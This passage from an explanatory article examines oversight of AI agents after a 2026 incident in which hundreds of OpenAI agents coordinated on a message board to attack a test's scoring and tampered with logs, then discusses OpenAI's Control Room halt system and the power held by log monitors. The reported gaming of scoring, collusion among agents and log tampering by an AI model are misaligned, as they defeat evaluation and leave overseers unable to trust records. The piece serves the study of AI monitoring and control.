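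OpenAI had the records but had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring so that possible problems automatically go to further review. The monitoring includes the reasoning that models write as they work.

At the end of August, three outside researchers published their own reconstruction, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), after spending six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Two of them worked for the evaluation group METR and the third for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main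 motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, which would have been very hard to work out without the agents' written reasoning.

A reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes one agent calling another agent's actions malicious and notes that the first agent refused to take part. Anyone at OpenAI who had read that passage when the agent wrote it would have learned of the attack while it was happening.

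Reconstructing events later also requires intact records. Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to fool the scoring system. A developer therefore needs to store records where the models it monitors cannot change them, for the same reason that Anthropic prevents its reviewers from editing the log of their own access.

OpenAI decided much of what the investigators could see. It defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July, and the report covers events from 26 June, so it mostly leaves out the earlier months of cooperation. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, which is valuable because they were in a position to know. Some readers on LessWrong still thought the terms were too restrictive, and one wanted the kind of access that US accident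 investigators have after a plane crash.

METR has since argued for deeper investigations, in which outsiders could trace such behaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's remedy would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This could take weeks or months. OpenAI included investigations of such incidents in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines it published in September, but a company's own guidelines do not give anyone else a right to the logs.

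### The 35-second halt

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections during research, internal use and public release. One is Control Room, a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene".

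The time to halt is counted from the decision to halt. In July the attack went on for days and the message board had existed for months, so the delay was in noticing that anything was wrong. A fast halt makes good monitoring more useful but can't replace it. The system covers research jobs, and the models that answer ChatGPT's customers run separately.

OpenAI has said little about who may order a halt. Its wording leaves open whether an engineer on duty, a safety team or an executive decides, and no public document seems to specify which. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published who may restart a job afterwards. That power could matter more, since an executive in a hurry might accept a halt and then reverse it minutes later.

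OpenAI's models now train without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). No one has to decide to stop the job in this situation, because whoever wrote the rule in effect gave the order in advance.

OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop the models if it fails, so an insider or a model shouldn't be able to keep a job running by crashing Control Room. But this also means that anyone who can crash it can stop the models and bring research to a standstill, whether or not OpenAI meant them to have that power.

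### The power of the people who monitor

The July attack is a strong reason to read more of the logs. Hundreds of agents took part, and the evidence was on OpenAI's own computers, but the people responsible had not looked at it. Reading logs can also expose an insider who asks an AI system to plant a secret loyalty.

A central monitoring team that reads all the logs would defeat the purpose of dividing research secrets into compartments. If AI agents do much of the research, their logs will contain pieces from every compartment, and the team could put them together. A spy would do better to get a job on that team than to hide a recorder in a meeting room.

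Developers can have fewer people read the records by giving most of the reading to AI, as both companies do. This shifts power to whoever writes the AI's instructions. Changing a few sentences could turn a filter that looks for employees stealing training methods into one that looks for employees talking to journalists. The edits to Grok's prompt showed that such changes take little work and that colleagues can easily miss them. Users noticed those edits because Grok's answers were public, but a monitor's reports go only to the people who run it.

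The same applies to customers. A year of somebody's conversations with a chatbot may reveal as much about them as the commercial records that Amodei did not want the government to analyse with Claude. Even a developer that reads the conversations only to find criminals has to store them, and a court, a government or its own future management could then use them for something else. Deleting them early is the safest protection against that, but it would also have destroyed most of the evidence about agents that cooperated unnoticed for months.

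Separating the powers would help more than choosing between these two dangers. One group could read the logs without being able to stop a model or ban a user, another could act on what the readers report, and someone outside the company could hold a copy of the logs that neither group can edit. Anthropic's log of its reviewers' access is a step in this direction, but it protects customers only if someone other than the reviewers checks it. Eligible business customers can ask Anthropic for records of who opened their data, but individual subscribers can't, and they have no other way to find out whether anyone has read their conversations.
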